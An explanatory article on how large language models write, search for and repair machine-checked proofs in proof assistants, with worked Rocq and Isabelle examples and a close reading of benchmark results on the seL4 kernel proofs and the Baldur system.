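# Using large language models to write and repair formal proofs in proof assistants

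## How a proof assistant works and what a language model adds

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people write mathematical proofs that the computer checks step by step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle/HOL. Mathematicians use them to verify difficult theorems, and computer scientists use them to prove things about software, such as that a function never reads past the end of an array. Until recently, experts wrote nearly all of these proofs by hand, which was slow. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, can now write many of them and can also repair old proofs that no longer pass the check.

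### A small proof in Rocq

Adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged: n + 0 = n. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, use this theorem to introduce Rocq. With the names slightly changed, the statement and its proof look like this:

```
Theorem add_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| k IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
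Qed.
```

Whether n + 0 = n needs a proof depends on how addition is defined. Rocq builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation S, so 1 is S 0 and 2 is S (S 0). Its definition of addition has two clauses, and the form of the first number determines which one applies: 0 + m is m, and S k + m is S (k + m). Rocq can therefore prove 0 + n = n by computation alone. But in n + 0 the first number is the unknown n, so neither clause applies. Splitting into cases isn't enough either, as the lecture notes *Induction* show with a failed attempt. The case n = 0 is easy, but the case n = S k requires k + 0 = k, which is the original problem again. Induction provides that equation as an assumption.

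The text between `Proof` and `Qed` is the proof script, and each command in it is a tactic. A tactic acts on the proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. Here is the state after every step:

| Tactic | Goals that remain | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | n + 0 = n, for every n | none |
| `induction` | 0 + 0 = 0, and S k + 0 = S k | for the second goal, IH: k + 0 = k |
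| `reflexivity` | S k + 0 = S k | IH: k + 0 = k |
| `simpl` | S (k + 0) = S k | IH: k + 0 = k |
| `rewrite IH` | S k = S k | IH: k + 0 = k |
| `reflexivity` | none | |

The tactic `reflexivity` closes an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing, `simpl` applies the definition of addition, and `rewrite IH` uses the induction hypothesis to replace k + 0 with k. According to the introductory textbook for Lean, a tactic either fails with an error or turns a goal into zero or more new goals. If there are no new goals, that branch of the proof is finished.

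### Why a bad suggestion is harmless

As tactics run, they assemble a proof term, a complete low-level version of the argument in Rocq's core logic. The command `Qed` passes this term to the kernel, a small part of the program that checks whether the term proves the stated theorem. Tactics can be large and complicated, and users can add their own, but according to *Introduction and Contents*, the opening chapter of Rocq's manual, even a buggy tactic cannot bring an incorrect proof into the system. Lean's kernel has the same role and only checks proof terms.

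Isabelle gets the same protection in a different way. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, traces its design to a memory shortage. In 1972, complete proofs easily filled the memory of the computers that ran Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF. In the successor system, Milner kept only the theorems and discarded the proof steps. The programming language guaranteed that a program could create a theorem only by applying the rules of logic to axioms and earlier theorems. Isabelle therefore provides no stored proof for an independent program to recheck, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel.

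Under either design, the source of a tactic makes no difference. Suppose a model rewrites in the wrong direction in the example above, replacing k with k + 0. The goal becomes S (k + 0 + 0) = S (k + 0), which is longer and no closer to a proof. Someone has to undo the step, but the system has not accepted anything false.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) found that a model's rounds of correction were slow and often circular, with the fix for one error introducing another. The model could edit files and run the Rocq compiler but couldn't see the interactive proof state, and it repeatedly had trouble with the names of hypotheses, which change as a proof evolves. A proof assistant also checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a wrong definition can make a valid proof worthless. Checkers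 themselves occasionally have bugs, such as the one Lean fixed in its kernel in July (Lean, 2026).

### How a claim about a program becomes a theorem

To prove something about a program, one first has to write down what the program should do. A common form has three parts: a precondition P, a program c and a postcondition Q, written together as {P} c {Q}. *Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of a Rocq course, defines this as an ordinary logical statement about states, where a state records the current value of every variable:

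$$\forall s, s'.\;\; \big(c \text{ takes } s \text{ to } s'\big) \wedge P(s) \;\rightarrow\; Q(s')$$

This means that if P holds at the start and the program finishes, Q holds at the end. So {X = 0} X := X + 1 {X = 1} is a theorem, and a user can prove it with tactics like any other.

A slightly harder example is {X < 4} X := X + 1 {X < 5}. The rule for assignments works backwards. For X < 5 to hold afterwards, X + 1 < 5 must hold beforehand, which is the same condition with X + 1 in place of X. The remaining goal is to show that X < 4 implies X + 1 < 5. This goal contains no program code, and a standard arithmetic tactic proves it. Longer proofs work the same way, with one rule for each construct of the language. Loops are the hard part because their rule needs an invariant, here a property that each pass through the loop preserves, and the person or model writing the proof usually has to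 invent it.

These statements need careful reading. The course chapter includes the triple `{True} while true do skip {False}`, which looks absurd but is a valid theorem. The postcondition only has to hold if the program finishes, and this loop never does. Anyone who also wants a guarantee that the program stops must specify that separately.

### What the proof of seL4 cost

For a real system the specification is much longer, and the proof longer still. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the microkernel's C code always behaves as a high-level specification prescribes. They assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and startup code are correct.

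The seL4 code came to 8,700 lines of C and the proof to about 200,000 lines of script, or roughly 23 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is a little higher counting only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, a figure from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about nine went into tools, libraries and other groundwork that a later project could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Writing the specification, a prototype and the C code took about 30 person-months, roughly an eighth of the effort spent on the proof. A verification of a Haskell library, cited by Bayazıt and colleagues, also needed much more proof than code, at 8.9 lines of proof per line of code.

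The proof has two stages, from the abstract specification to a detailed executable one and from there to the C code. In the first and larger stage, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, which for a whole system are properties that hold before and after every operation. For example, every backward link in a scheduler queue must point to the right entry. Invariants like this take a lot of work because the proof must check the code that manages the queue and also show that nothing else in the kernel can damage the queue.

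This also explains why later changes can take so much work to verify. Klein and colleagues found that local optimisations took little effort to re-verify, and that a new system call that took a day to write needed less than a person-week of proof work. But another change, to less than 5% of the code, broke key invariants and took about a person-year to re-verify.

Trustworthy Systems counts 144 bugs that the C verification exposed, on top of 16 that testing and early use had found. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need only about six person-years of proof work, but few software projects could justify even that. A machine checks the finished script, so nearly all of the effort goes into finding it, and a language model might take over that part.

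### Predicting a step, writing a proof, repairing a proof

A model can help in three ways. It can predict the next step by proposing tactics for the current proof state. The proof assistant runs them, the model receives the resulting states, and an outer program decides which states to pursue, usually by tree search. The model can also write the whole proof from the theorem's statement and accompanying definitions, or it can repair a proof that fails.

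The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares generating a proof step by step with writing it all at once. Working step by step lets a system try several tactics at each point and merge branches that reach the same state, but the search is slow and needs constant exchange with the proof assistant. Writing a whole proof is fast and needs no such exchange, but the model can't see the intermediate proof states. In the Rocq example, it would have to write `rewrite IH` without having seen the goal S (k + 0) = S k. In a long script, one misjudged state spoils everything after it.

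Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tried to reduce this weakness through training. They took about 200,000 steps from the seL4 proofs and had a model explain in words what each step did to the proof state. They then trained a small model of 7 billion parameters on the result, to teach it to track the state without repeatedly consulting Isabelle. Many newer systems don't fit one category. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, describe agents that plan, look up lemmas, write proofs and repair them, while keeping their partial results.

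Researchers use the word "repair" for two different tasks. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) mentions both in one sentence about earlier work.

In error-driven repair, a model uses the error message to fix its own failed proof. If a model tried to prove n + 0 = n by splitting into cases instead of by induction, Rocq would report that there is no hypothesis called IH, and the model could then switch to `induction`. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) provides 260,000 training examples for this task, each with a faulty Lean proof, the error message and proof state, and a corrected proof. Such data had been scarce because public collections mostly contain finished proofs rather than failed attempts.

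Repair after a change means restoring a proof that used to check. Suppose the maintainers of a library redefine addition to recurse on the second number instead of the first. Lean already defines addition this way, so n + 0 = n holds by computation and 0 + n = n needs induction, according to the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. After the change, n + 0 = n is still true and easier to prove, but the old script fails. The tactic `simpl` now leads directly to S k = S k, leaving no k + 0 for `rewrite IH` to replace. A real case is *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), where the proof of a garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory, had to be extended to data that programs can modify.

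Repairing a failed first attempt at a proof is a different job from repairing a proof that a later change has broken. A failed first attempt may concern a theorem that nobody has proved and that could even be false. After a change, the old proof is a great help, but the theorem's statement may also need revision, and then someone must judge whether the new statement still expresses what users care about. A good result on one job is therefore weak evidence about the other.

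### What a success rate counts

Most papers report the share of theorems in a test set for which a system found an accepted proof. Proof assistants have commands that let a user skip a proof and come back to it later, so papers need a rule for what counts as accepted. Zhang and colleagues count a proof only if Isabelle accepts it without errors, it solves every goal and it contains none of these commands.

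The number of tries matters just as much. The usual measure is pass@k, under which a theorem counts as solved if at least one of the first k attempts succeeds, in the definition of *TheoremBench* (2026). Researchers often estimate it from a larger batch. If c of n independent attempts succeed, the estimate, as *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) gives it, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

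Pass@k is one minus the chance that k attempts drawn from a batch all fail. With two successes in ten attempts, the same model scores 20% on pass@1 and 1 − 70/210, or about 67%, on pass@4, because it is allowed more attempts.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but in error-driven repair each attempt builds on the last. In the repair setting of *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, "Pass@32" means success within 32 rounds of repair rather than in 32 independent attempts. Budgets also vary greatly. Jiang and colleagues list results on miniF2F, a widely used set of competition and course problems, with budgets ranging from one attempt with at most 100 model queries to 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each.

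A repair rate also depends on which failures are counted. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), a mechanical edit of a single name fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs to which it could apply. This rate covers one kind of breakage that happened to suit one kind of fix, and the paper warns against reading it as a measure of proof repair in general.

Even with equal budgets, success rates on different theorem sets are not comparable. Leading systems solve over 90% of miniF2F, while the success rate for Lean on a large benchmark of verified programming was 27% when the benchmark was released, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Difficulty can also vary within one set. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its theorems from real verification projects and groups them by how many layers of definitions they depend on. Gemini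 3 Pro proved 38.0% of the theorems with one to three layers and 21.1% of those with seven or more, so a larger share of shallow theorems would have raised its overall score.

Zhang and colleagues' small model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, which they compare with an earlier best of 27.06%. The earlier figure comes from a different selection of 340 theorems, so although the new system is probably better, the two percentages can't show by how much. A success rate also doesn't measure how much labour is saved, because it counts a one-line lemma the same as a proof that took an expert a month. Bayazıt and colleagues found that models do significantly better on short proofs, so the unproved half of the theorems probably contains most of the work.

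## A search over proof steps for the seL4 operating system kernel

Programs that predict the next step of a proof are older than large language models. TacticToe, for example, used classical machine learning to choose tactics in the proof assistant HOL4. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever gave the task to a language model, GPT-f, which proposed steps in the formal language Metamath. In 2023 the LeanDojo project added a lookup. Its prover, ReProver, first picked lemmas from Lean's library that seemed relevant to the current proof state, and then passed them to the model together with the state. (A lemma is a theorem whose main use is in proving other theorems.)

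These systems worked mainly on isolated mathematical problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied next-step prediction to the proofs of seL4. Its system pairs a small language model with older, purely logical tools that test, correct or finish what the model proposes. The system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the evaluation, but did much better on short proofs than long ones.

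### A theorem about swapping capabilities

seL4 controls access through capabilities, tokens that give a program the right to use some object, such as a region of memory. The kernel keeps them in slots, and its operation `cap_swap` exchanges the contents of two slots. One theorem in the seL4 proof states that a swap cannot create a dangling pointer, meaning a pointer to an object that isn't there. It has the form {P} c {Q}, and with the variables renamed it looks like this:

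```
{ valid_objs and valid_cap x and valid_cap y
  and tcb_cap_valid x b and tcb_cap_valid y a }
cap_swap x a y b
{ valid_objs }
```

The condition `valid_objs` means that there are no dangling pointers. It stands on both sides, so the theorem is about preserving an invariant. The remaining conditions require x and y to be valid capabilities, each acceptable in the slot it is about to enter. The human proof is short:

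```
apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)
   (* replace cap_swap by its definition *)
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs | simp split del: if_split)+
   (* work backwards through the operations *)
done
```

The first line replaces `cap_swap` in the goal with a sequence of smaller operations that store y in slot a, store x in slot b and do some bookkeeping. The tactic `wp`, short for "weakest precondition", then works backwards through the sequence, much as the assignment rule did for X := X + 1. It needs an already proved lemma for each operation, such as `set_cap_valid_objs` for storing a capability. The bar lets Isabelle use either `wp` or `simp`, and the plus sign repeats the choice until neither makes progress. The alternation matters because `simp` can reduce the conditions that `wp` produces, and `wp` can then work on the reduced goal.

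He and colleagues gave this theorem to two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. One attempt began with the same line as the human proof but then used `wp` without the lemma, leaving seven goals unproved. The other used a rule named `hoare_seq_ext`, which Isabelle could not find. Both models identified the seL4 setting and chose some sensible tactics, but they lacked information about how `wp` behaves in this project and which lemmas its library contains. Several rounds of error messages did not help.

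### Turning old proofs into training data

The existing seL4 proofs contain that knowledge. Lin, Cao and colleagues had already extracted them into a benchmark for *FVEL* (2024). They parsed seL4's build files to find which files import which, loaded each file with its dependencies, and replayed its proofs one step at a time, saving the state Isabelle returned after each step. The benchmark contains 29,125 lemmas with 200,646 proof steps. An average proof has about seven steps, and the longest has 963.

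Lin and colleagues used the data to train models that write whole proofs about C programs, with modest results. After training, one 8-billion-parameter model solved 81 of 1,000 problems from SV-COMP, a standard verification benchmark, up from 69. Whole-proof training suits this material badly, according to He and colleagues, because there are few proofs and the scripts don't show most of the reasoning. A model can learn little from a line like `apply wp` unless it is also given the goal the line was applied to.

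So He and colleagues cut the proofs into pairs, each with a proof state and the step the human took from it. The `cap_swap` proof gives one pair with the original goal and the `simp` line, another with the unfolded goal and the `wp` line, and so on. The 26,081 theorems in the training set gave 181,887 pairs. They trained two small models on these pairs, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 7 and 1.7 billion parameters. A small model takes little compute to run, which matters because a single search can use thousands of suggestions.

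Lin and colleagues set aside three groups of theorems for evaluation. They drew a validation set of 1,115 theorems and a test set of 1,077 at random. The third set, "test-hard", contains 852 theorems from three parts of the project that do not appear in the training data.

### One round of the search

The program runs a best-first search over a tree of proof states. The root is the initial state, and every step that Isabelle accepts leads to a new state further down. In each round, the program takes up to five of the highest-scoring unexplored states, and the model proposes 128 steps for each. The program can return to an early branch whenever that branch scores better than the newer ones. The model is given only the current state, which is enough in principle because whether a state is provable doesn't depend on how the search reached it.

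Isabelle runs all the proposed steps and rejects many of them. Fixed rules then use the errors to try to repair each rejected line, without a language model. If the tactic was wrong, the rules keep the lemmas that the model named and combine them with the most common tactics, for instance the top 12. If the model cited a lemma that doesn't exist, the rules substitute the most similarly spelled names from 128 facts that Isabelle's relevance filter picks for the goal.

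The program next discards states that are duplicates or false. To find duplicates, a tool called SolveDirect treats two states as theorems and checks whether each follows directly from the other. False states arise because a tactic can turn a true goal into a false one without making a logical error. Suppose the goal is to prove that every number is even or odd, and a tactic reduces it to the left half. The new goal, that every number is even, implies the old one but is false. A search that doesn't discard such a state could spend hours trying to prove it.

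Two older Isabelle tools look for counterexamples. QuickCheck tries random values and would soon find the value 1 in the example. Nitpick translates the goal into a search over small finite models, which it passes to a solver. The program drops the state if either tool finds a counterexample, but the state may still be false if neither does.

The effect can be large. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, leaving about 2,250 steps to follow. But this theorem isn't typical. The tools found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, and 11.1 in searches where they found any, so they must have found none in nearly nine searches out of ten. He and colleagues report that this filter saves effort but does not directly raise the success rate.

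### How the score treats long proofs

The program has to decide which of the remaining states to explore next. It uses the probability that the model assigned to each step on the way there. For a state reached after L steps, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L^{\alpha}}$$

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first step, p₂ to the second and so on, and α is a setting that controls how much length counts. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

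Take one path of two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another of five steps with probability 0.6 each. With natural logarithms, the first sum is −0.693 − 0.916 = −1.609 and the second is 5 × (−0.511) = −2.554. What happens next depends on α:

| α | Two steps (0.5 and 0.4) | Five steps (0.6 each) | Explored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.609 | −2.554 | two steps |
| 0.5 | −1.609 / 1.414 = −1.138 | −2.554 / 2.236 = −1.142 | two steps, narrowly |
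| 1 | −1.609 / 2 = −0.805 | −2.554 / 5 = −0.511 | five steps |

With α = 0, the score ranks paths by their total probability, here 0.20 against 0.08. Each further step lowers a path's score, so the search keeps returning to short paths. With α = 1, the score is an average per step, so a long path of likely steps ranks above a short path of unlikely ones. He and colleagues used α = 1.

That choice gives a 30-step proof a chance, but with α = 1 a long sequence of plausible but pointless simplifications doesn't lower the score either. The probability measures how common a step is in a given state, and a common step may not bring the proof any closer to completion.

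### Sledgehammer as the last resort

If the search uses up its budget, the program tries Sledgehammer on the 16 highest-scoring states. Sledgehammer is Isabelle's hammer, a tool that passes a goal to automatic provers. It selects library facts that may be relevant (2,048 in this setup) and translates them and the goal into a form that provers such as Z3, E and Vampire can handle. If a prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild it as an ordinary Isabelle step, which Isabelle's kernel checks like any other.

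Even when the search can't finish a proof alone, it can make the goal easy enough for Sledgehammer. For example, one seL4 lemma states that a certain relation between two capabilities is symmetric. The language model generated a step that split the proof by the kind of the first capability. Simplification left a handful of cases, and Sledgehammer found a one-line proof for each. The human proof instead reduces the equality to an implication in one direction.

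### Results on seL4 and elsewhere

The system proved 2,167 theorems (77.6%) with the larger model and 1,965 (70.4%) with the smaller one. Sledgehammer alone proved 1,124 (40.3%). Two earlier methods in which a model writes the whole proof, Selene and the one from Lin and colleagues, each proved fewer than 8%.

The percentages are based on the roughly 2,790 theorems, out of 3,044 in the three sets, that He and colleagues counted as still valid. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The failure analysis lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the overall rate 75.8%. The reported rate for the ordinary test set is 89.0%, but the 811 proofs the system found there amount to between 80% and 82%. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison with Sledgehammer much.

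On the test-hard set the system proved 568 theorems, about 70%. Despite its name, this set isn't harder by the obvious measures. According to statistics from Lin and colleagues, its proofs average 5.5 steps, against 8.1 in the ordinary test set, and its files depend on fewer layers of other files. Sledgehammer also does about equally well on both sets. But the theorems come from parts of the project that the model never saw in training, which probably explains the drop of about 10 points. For an engineer who wants help with a new module, 70% is therefore a better guide than the overall figure.

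The advantage over Sledgehammer shrinks further away from seL4. He and colleagues ran the system, without new training, on three projects from Isabelle's public archive and on a set of small programs with loops:

| Theorems | Number | Sledgehammer | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | about 2,790 | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Semantics of x86 processors | 86 | 32.6% | 65.1% |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 188 | 48.4% | 58.0% |
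| Verification of SAT solvers | 564 | 48.0% | 55.1% |
| Code2Inv (loop invariants) | 399 | 12.8% | 22.6% |

The lead is 32.5 points on the x86 project, whose subject resembles seL4's, and between 7 and 10 points on the other three. Much of what the model learned seems to be specific to low-level systems code. This is unsurprising, since much of the difficulty in the `cap_swap` example lay in knowing the library.

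Since the seL4 proofs are public, the models may also have seen the test proofs during training. But differences between the generated and human proofs suggest that the models were not simply recalling them. The generated proofs resemble the human ones less as they get longer, and even among proofs of one or two lines, only 16.7% are identical. For one theorem about how the kernel handles memory faults, the human proof is a single compound tactic that relies on five special lemmas. The system found a 29-step proof that uses none of these lemmas, and at four points the model proposed an intermediate condition that kept the goal manageable. Isabelle accepts both proofs, although the longer script has more lines that could fail when the code changes.

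Of the successful searches, 58.4% finished within 10 minutes, 73.4% within 30 minutes and 80.8% within two hours. A few very slow ones raise the average to 139 minutes. The paper gives a two-hour limit for all methods, yet about a fifth of the system's successes took longer. If the limit applied only to the rival methods, applying it to the system too would reduce its success rate from 77.6% to about 63%, still far above Sledgehammer's.

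### How much work the system saves

He and colleagues also counted lines of proof, since a success rate does not account for proof length. Their system proved more than three quarters of the theorems, but the human proofs of those theorems total 6,235 lines, or 36.2% of all the proof lines in the evaluation. For the theorems that Sledgehammer could prove, the share is 15.0%. The human proofs average about three lines for the theorems the system solved and at least 16 for the unsolved ones.

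The system's success rate falls steadily as the human proof gets longer. It proved around 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The over 300 it failed to prove account for close to half of all its failures.

He and colleagues also state that the system reduces expert effort by 79.8%. This figure comes from a simulation without an expert. For each theorem, they gave the search the first tenth of the existing human proof, then the first two tenths and so on, and recorded when it could complete the rest. If it needed the first 30% of the lines, they counted a saving of 70%. The 79.8% is the average over all theorems. In an earlier version of the paper, they used a different formula and got 71.1%.

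Theorems that the system proves without any help account for 77.6 of the 79.8 points of this saving, so the simulated cooperation adds only 2.2. Giving the system the first half of a correct proof raised the completion rate only from 77.6% to 79.2%, and even with the first nine tenths it still failed on 14% of the theorems. The hard steps apparently often come late in a proof. The calculation also gives short and long theorems equal weight, and it assumes that the person starts by writing correct lines and loses no time waiting for failed searches. The 36.2% of proof lines is a more cautious estimate, though lines are also only a rough measure of labour.

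### Which parts of the system matter

Training made the greatest difference. With tree search but without Sledgehammer, the Mistral and Qwen models proved 0.0% and 0.1% of the theorems before training, and 59.8% and 57.1% after it. Using Sledgehammer at the end accounts for most of the further increase to 77.6% and 70.4%.

He and colleagues also replaced their trained model with DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger general-purpose model, on a random sample of 200 theorems. They used a sample because a search with a commercial model cost about $4.10 per theorem. DeepSeek alone proved 5.5%. Tree search raised this to 12.5%, a lookup of similar proof steps and relevant lemmas to 33.0%, and Sledgehammer to 52.0%. The full system with the small trained model proved 70.0% of the same sample.

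These increments depend on the order in which the components are added. Sledgehammer alone proves about 40% of seL4 theorems, so it would have looked like the main contributor if it had been added first. Still, the comparison shows that a large model without knowledge of the project did worse than a small model with it, at least in this setup, where the model has to propose single steps.

For 77 theorems, none of the model's first suggestions was a valid step, so the search would have ended immediately without the rules for repairing rejected steps. With these rules, the system proved 19 of the 77 (24.7%).

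### Why searches fail

He and colleagues logged 7.77 million attempted steps for the 241 validation theorems that the system could not prove, about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of them with an error. In 60.1% of those errors, the step cited a fact that didn't exist or wasn't available at that point, and in another 17.9%, the tactic didn't fit the goal. Since the model receives only the proof state, it has to recall lemma names from training. The larger models' attempts at `cap_swap` had the same weakness.

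On the two test sets, only 3.7% of failed searches ended within ten steps of the root, and 72% went beyond 30 steps. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the searches were making real progress when they ran out of budget. That may be true of some, but with α = 1 a search can go deep without getting closer to a proof, and 30 steps is a lot in a project whose proofs average about seven.

They also suggest that 23 of the 241 validation failures were impossible tasks, because Lin and colleagues had dropped an assumption when they extracted the theorem from its file. Their evidence is that QuickCheck found a counterexample at some point in each of these searches. This is weak evidence, since a bad step from a provable theorem also produces states with counterexamples, and only a counterexample to the initial state would show that the task was impossible.

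### Looking up similar proof states instead of training

Training a model on each project is inconvenient, and the model's knowledge becomes outdated as the library changes. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply this knowledge by looking it up, using ordinary models without training them on the project. It searches old proofs for points where the remaining goal had a similar structure, whereas earlier systems of this kind searched for theorems with similar wording.

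To prepare, Ahn and colleagues replayed existing seL4 proofs and stored 72,749 intermediate goals, each with the commands that completed the proof from there. When a search reaches a new goal, PROMISE finds the 30 stored goals with the most similar structure, reorders them by how closely their subject matches the theorem's, and keeps a few. The model receives their proofs as templates, with the lemma names removed. A second lookup supplies the names of available lemmas, and Isabelle confirms that the definitions among them exist. This addresses the references to nonexistent facts that made up most of the errors in the search by He and colleagues.

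PROMISE keeps at most six states at each depth, starts with 12 suggestions per state, and stops at a depth of 12. It scores a state by

$$s = -k - 0.01\,L + 0.25\,\Delta + b$$

where k is the number of goals left, L the length of the proof so far, Δ the number of goals that the last step removed, and b a bonus for tactics that the system has rarely used. The number of goals dominates. If a step reduces three goals to two in a script of length four, the state scores −2 − 0.04 + 0.25 = −1.79 before the bonus, against −3.04 if all three remain. Unlike the model's confidence, this rewards visible progress. But it also punishes a useful split into cases, such as the one that opened the way for Sledgehammer in the symmetry lemma, because a split increases the number of goals.

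Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 223 seL4 theorems in three levels of difficulty. They compared it with Rango, a system for Rocq that looks up earlier proofs and lemmas by keyword, which they rewrote for Isabelle. The two lower levels have 100 theorems each:

| Model | Level 1: Rango | Level 1: PROMISE | Level 2: Rango | Level 2: PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57 | 77 | 21 | 36 |
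| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35 | 85 | 14 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 69 | 35 | 33 |

On the 23 hardest theorems, which they tried only with Qwen, PROMISE proved seven and Rango three.

GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models, gained least from PROMISE and did worse with it than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions restricted GPT-4.1 to a narrower approach than it would have used without them. If so, PROMISE may help less with better models.

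One of their examples also shows how repetitive the seL4 proofs are. To prove a theorem named `akernel_invs`, PROMISE found a stored theorem, `akernel_invs_det_ext`, that differs from it only in a type annotation and has exactly the same proof. Ahn and colleagues had excluded the target theorem from the lookup, but not its near-duplicates. The same repetition probably helps any model trained on a random selection of seL4 theorems, including the one from He and colleagues. Copying from neighbouring proofs is legitimate, since engineers do it too, but both systems should do worse on a new module that has no such neighbours. He and colleagues raise this objection to lookups in particular and warn that a poor match can make the generated proof worse, although a lookup helped DeepSeek considerably in their own experiment.

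No common test set exists to show which approach is better. For example, the whole-proof method Selene proved 5.6% of the theorems in the evaluation by He and colleagues, while the version that Ahn and colleagues rebuilt proved 54% at their lowest level. The whole-proof results of Zhang and colleagues come from another selection of seL4 theorems.

### What the short trials leave open about agents

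The failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on `cap_swap` are weak evidence of what current AI systems can do with seL4. The two models reasoned for about a minute without web search, and He and colleagues returned error messages to them for a few rounds. People now use such models for proofs as agents that can search the project's files for lemmas, try a tactic, look at the resulting state and continue for hours. Finding `set_cap_valid_objs` in the library would have been an easy first task for an agent. Newer models have also replaced both.

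*Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.2 outlined a formal topology text in Isabelle and Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the proofs. Both ran in an automated loop with occasional human guidance. In 19 active days they produced 78,277 lines with 693 proved statements. Textbooks cover topology far better than the internals of seL4, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but a model that can sustain such a project can clearly do more than a one-minute trial shows. He et al. propose that a large model plan the proof and break it into parts while small trained models search for the individual steps.

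Members of the seL4 community are also interested in such combinations. In an abstract for September's seL4 Summit (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argues that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to formal methods and promises a demonstration with seL4.

New kernel features would be a more demanding test than any of these benchmarks. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company finished proving the correctness of a version of seL4 for real-time systems that run critical and less critical tasks side by side. The proof, which covers RISC-V processors, took years because supporting these systems changes large parts of the kernel. For such a change, engineers first have to work out the new specification, the invariants and the lemmas that connect them. Both Ahn and colleagues and He and colleagues start after that point, with theorems that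 people had already stated and knew how to prove.

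## Writing a whole proof and revising it from error messages

The search over seL4 proofs calls Isabelle after every step, sometimes thousands of times for one theorem. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) introduced the first system in which a large language model instead writes the whole proof at once and, if Isabelle rejects it, revises it from the error message.

### Training on complete proofs

Baldur uses Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. First and colleagues trained it further on theorems from Isabelle's library and its public archive. They took an existing dataset that split the proofs into single steps, each with its proof state, then rejoined the steps and dropped the states, which made up most of the text. In each training example, the input is a theorem's statement and the target is the whole human-written proof.

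To prove a new theorem, Baldur's model writes up to 64 candidate proofs, which Isabelle then checks. Generating and checking can run on separate machines, which saves time on the expensive one. The model needed about 35 seconds to write 64 proofs, while an earlier search with a smaller language model used the same hardware for 216 seconds per theorem. That search had proved 39.0% of the theorems it tried from the same collection. Baldur's 8-billion-parameter model proved 40.7% of 6,336 test theorems, and 47.5% when it also received the text before the theorem in its file. Of the proofs that this extra text made possible, First and colleagues examined five, and the model had adapted a nearby proof in three of them.

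The best Isabelle system at the time was Thor, in which a language model generates intermediate statements and Sledgehammer proves them. Thor proved 57.0% of the theorems, more than Baldur, but Baldur proved a further 8.7% that Thor could not, so together they proved 65.7%. First and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test proofs may have been in Minerva's original training data.

### A failed proof and its error message

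One of the test theorems concerns a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). It states that applying f to a sum over a set A gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. In one attempt, Baldur wrote the following proof, shown here with comments added:

```
proof (induct A)
   (* induction on the set A *)
  case (insert x A)
   (* add one more element, x *)
  thus ?case
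    by (simp add: assms(2))
   (* uses f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) *)
qed simp
   (* the empty set *)
```

Isabelle rejected the first line:

```
Step error: Unable to figure out induct rule
At command "proof" (line 1)
```

The plan is sensible. If the equation holds for a set, it should still hold after adding one more element. But this kind of induction only reaches finite sets, and the theorem doesn't require A to be finite. The human proof therefore treats finite and infinite sets separately. A working proof from Baldur instead names an induction rule that covers both:

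```
by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)
   (simp_all add: assms)
```

Baldur's generation model wrote this version in a separate attempt, without seeing the error message, but the version makes the change the error points to. Sledgehammer can't prove the theorem with its default settings because the proof needs induction.

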